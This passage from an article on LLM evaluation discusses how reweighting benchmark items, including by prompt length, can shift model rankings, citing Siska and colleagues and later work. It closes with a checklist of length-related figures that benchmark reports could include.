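Reweighting benchmark items has changed model rankings. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested models of the GPT-4 generation on four benchmarks and grouped items on which the models had similar results. Weighting items by these groups, instead of equally as is usual, moved some models by up to five places.

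In a test of 100,000 sets of random weights, scores changed by up to 10%. On ANLI, which tests whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half of the sets. On CNN/Daily Mail, which tests summaries of news articles, the order almost never changed.

The random weights are weaker evidence than they look because they are unrelated to any property of the items, and the variation they cause is almost exactly the ordinary sampling error. On ANLI's 1,200 items, a score near 50% has a standard deviation of 1.4 points under such weights, and its standard error is also 1.4 points. Two models that swap places half the time under these weights are tied. But weights that follow length can reverse a gap far larger than the sampling error, as they do between A and B. Siska and colleagues left the effect of prompt length for later research.

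Later work has looked for results that depend less on the mix of items. Zhou and colleagues plot a model's success rate against the level of each demand and measure its ability by the area under the curve, so adding more easy items doesn't raise this measure. The area still depends on which levels the scale covers, just as the area in *ATLAS* depends on the longest input.

### What to report

The following figures would let readers judge the role of length without rerunning the benchmark.

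- **Unit and tokenizer.** Give lengths in characters or words as well as tokens, and name the tokenizer. State whether the count includes the instructions, answer options and attached documents.
- **Length distribution.** Give the median, the quartiles and the longest item, for the whole benchmark and for each topic.
- **Correlation for each model.** Give its 95% interval, the pass rate and the length slope, and keep the sign convention clear. If items share a problem or a document, the interval has to allow for that.
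- **Results by length band.** Give the number of items and each model's pass rate in every band, with the limits of the bands fixed before anyone sees the results.
- **Adjusted and unadjusted scores.** Print them side by side, with the method, the control variables and the reference mix of lengths. Name any model whose rank changes.
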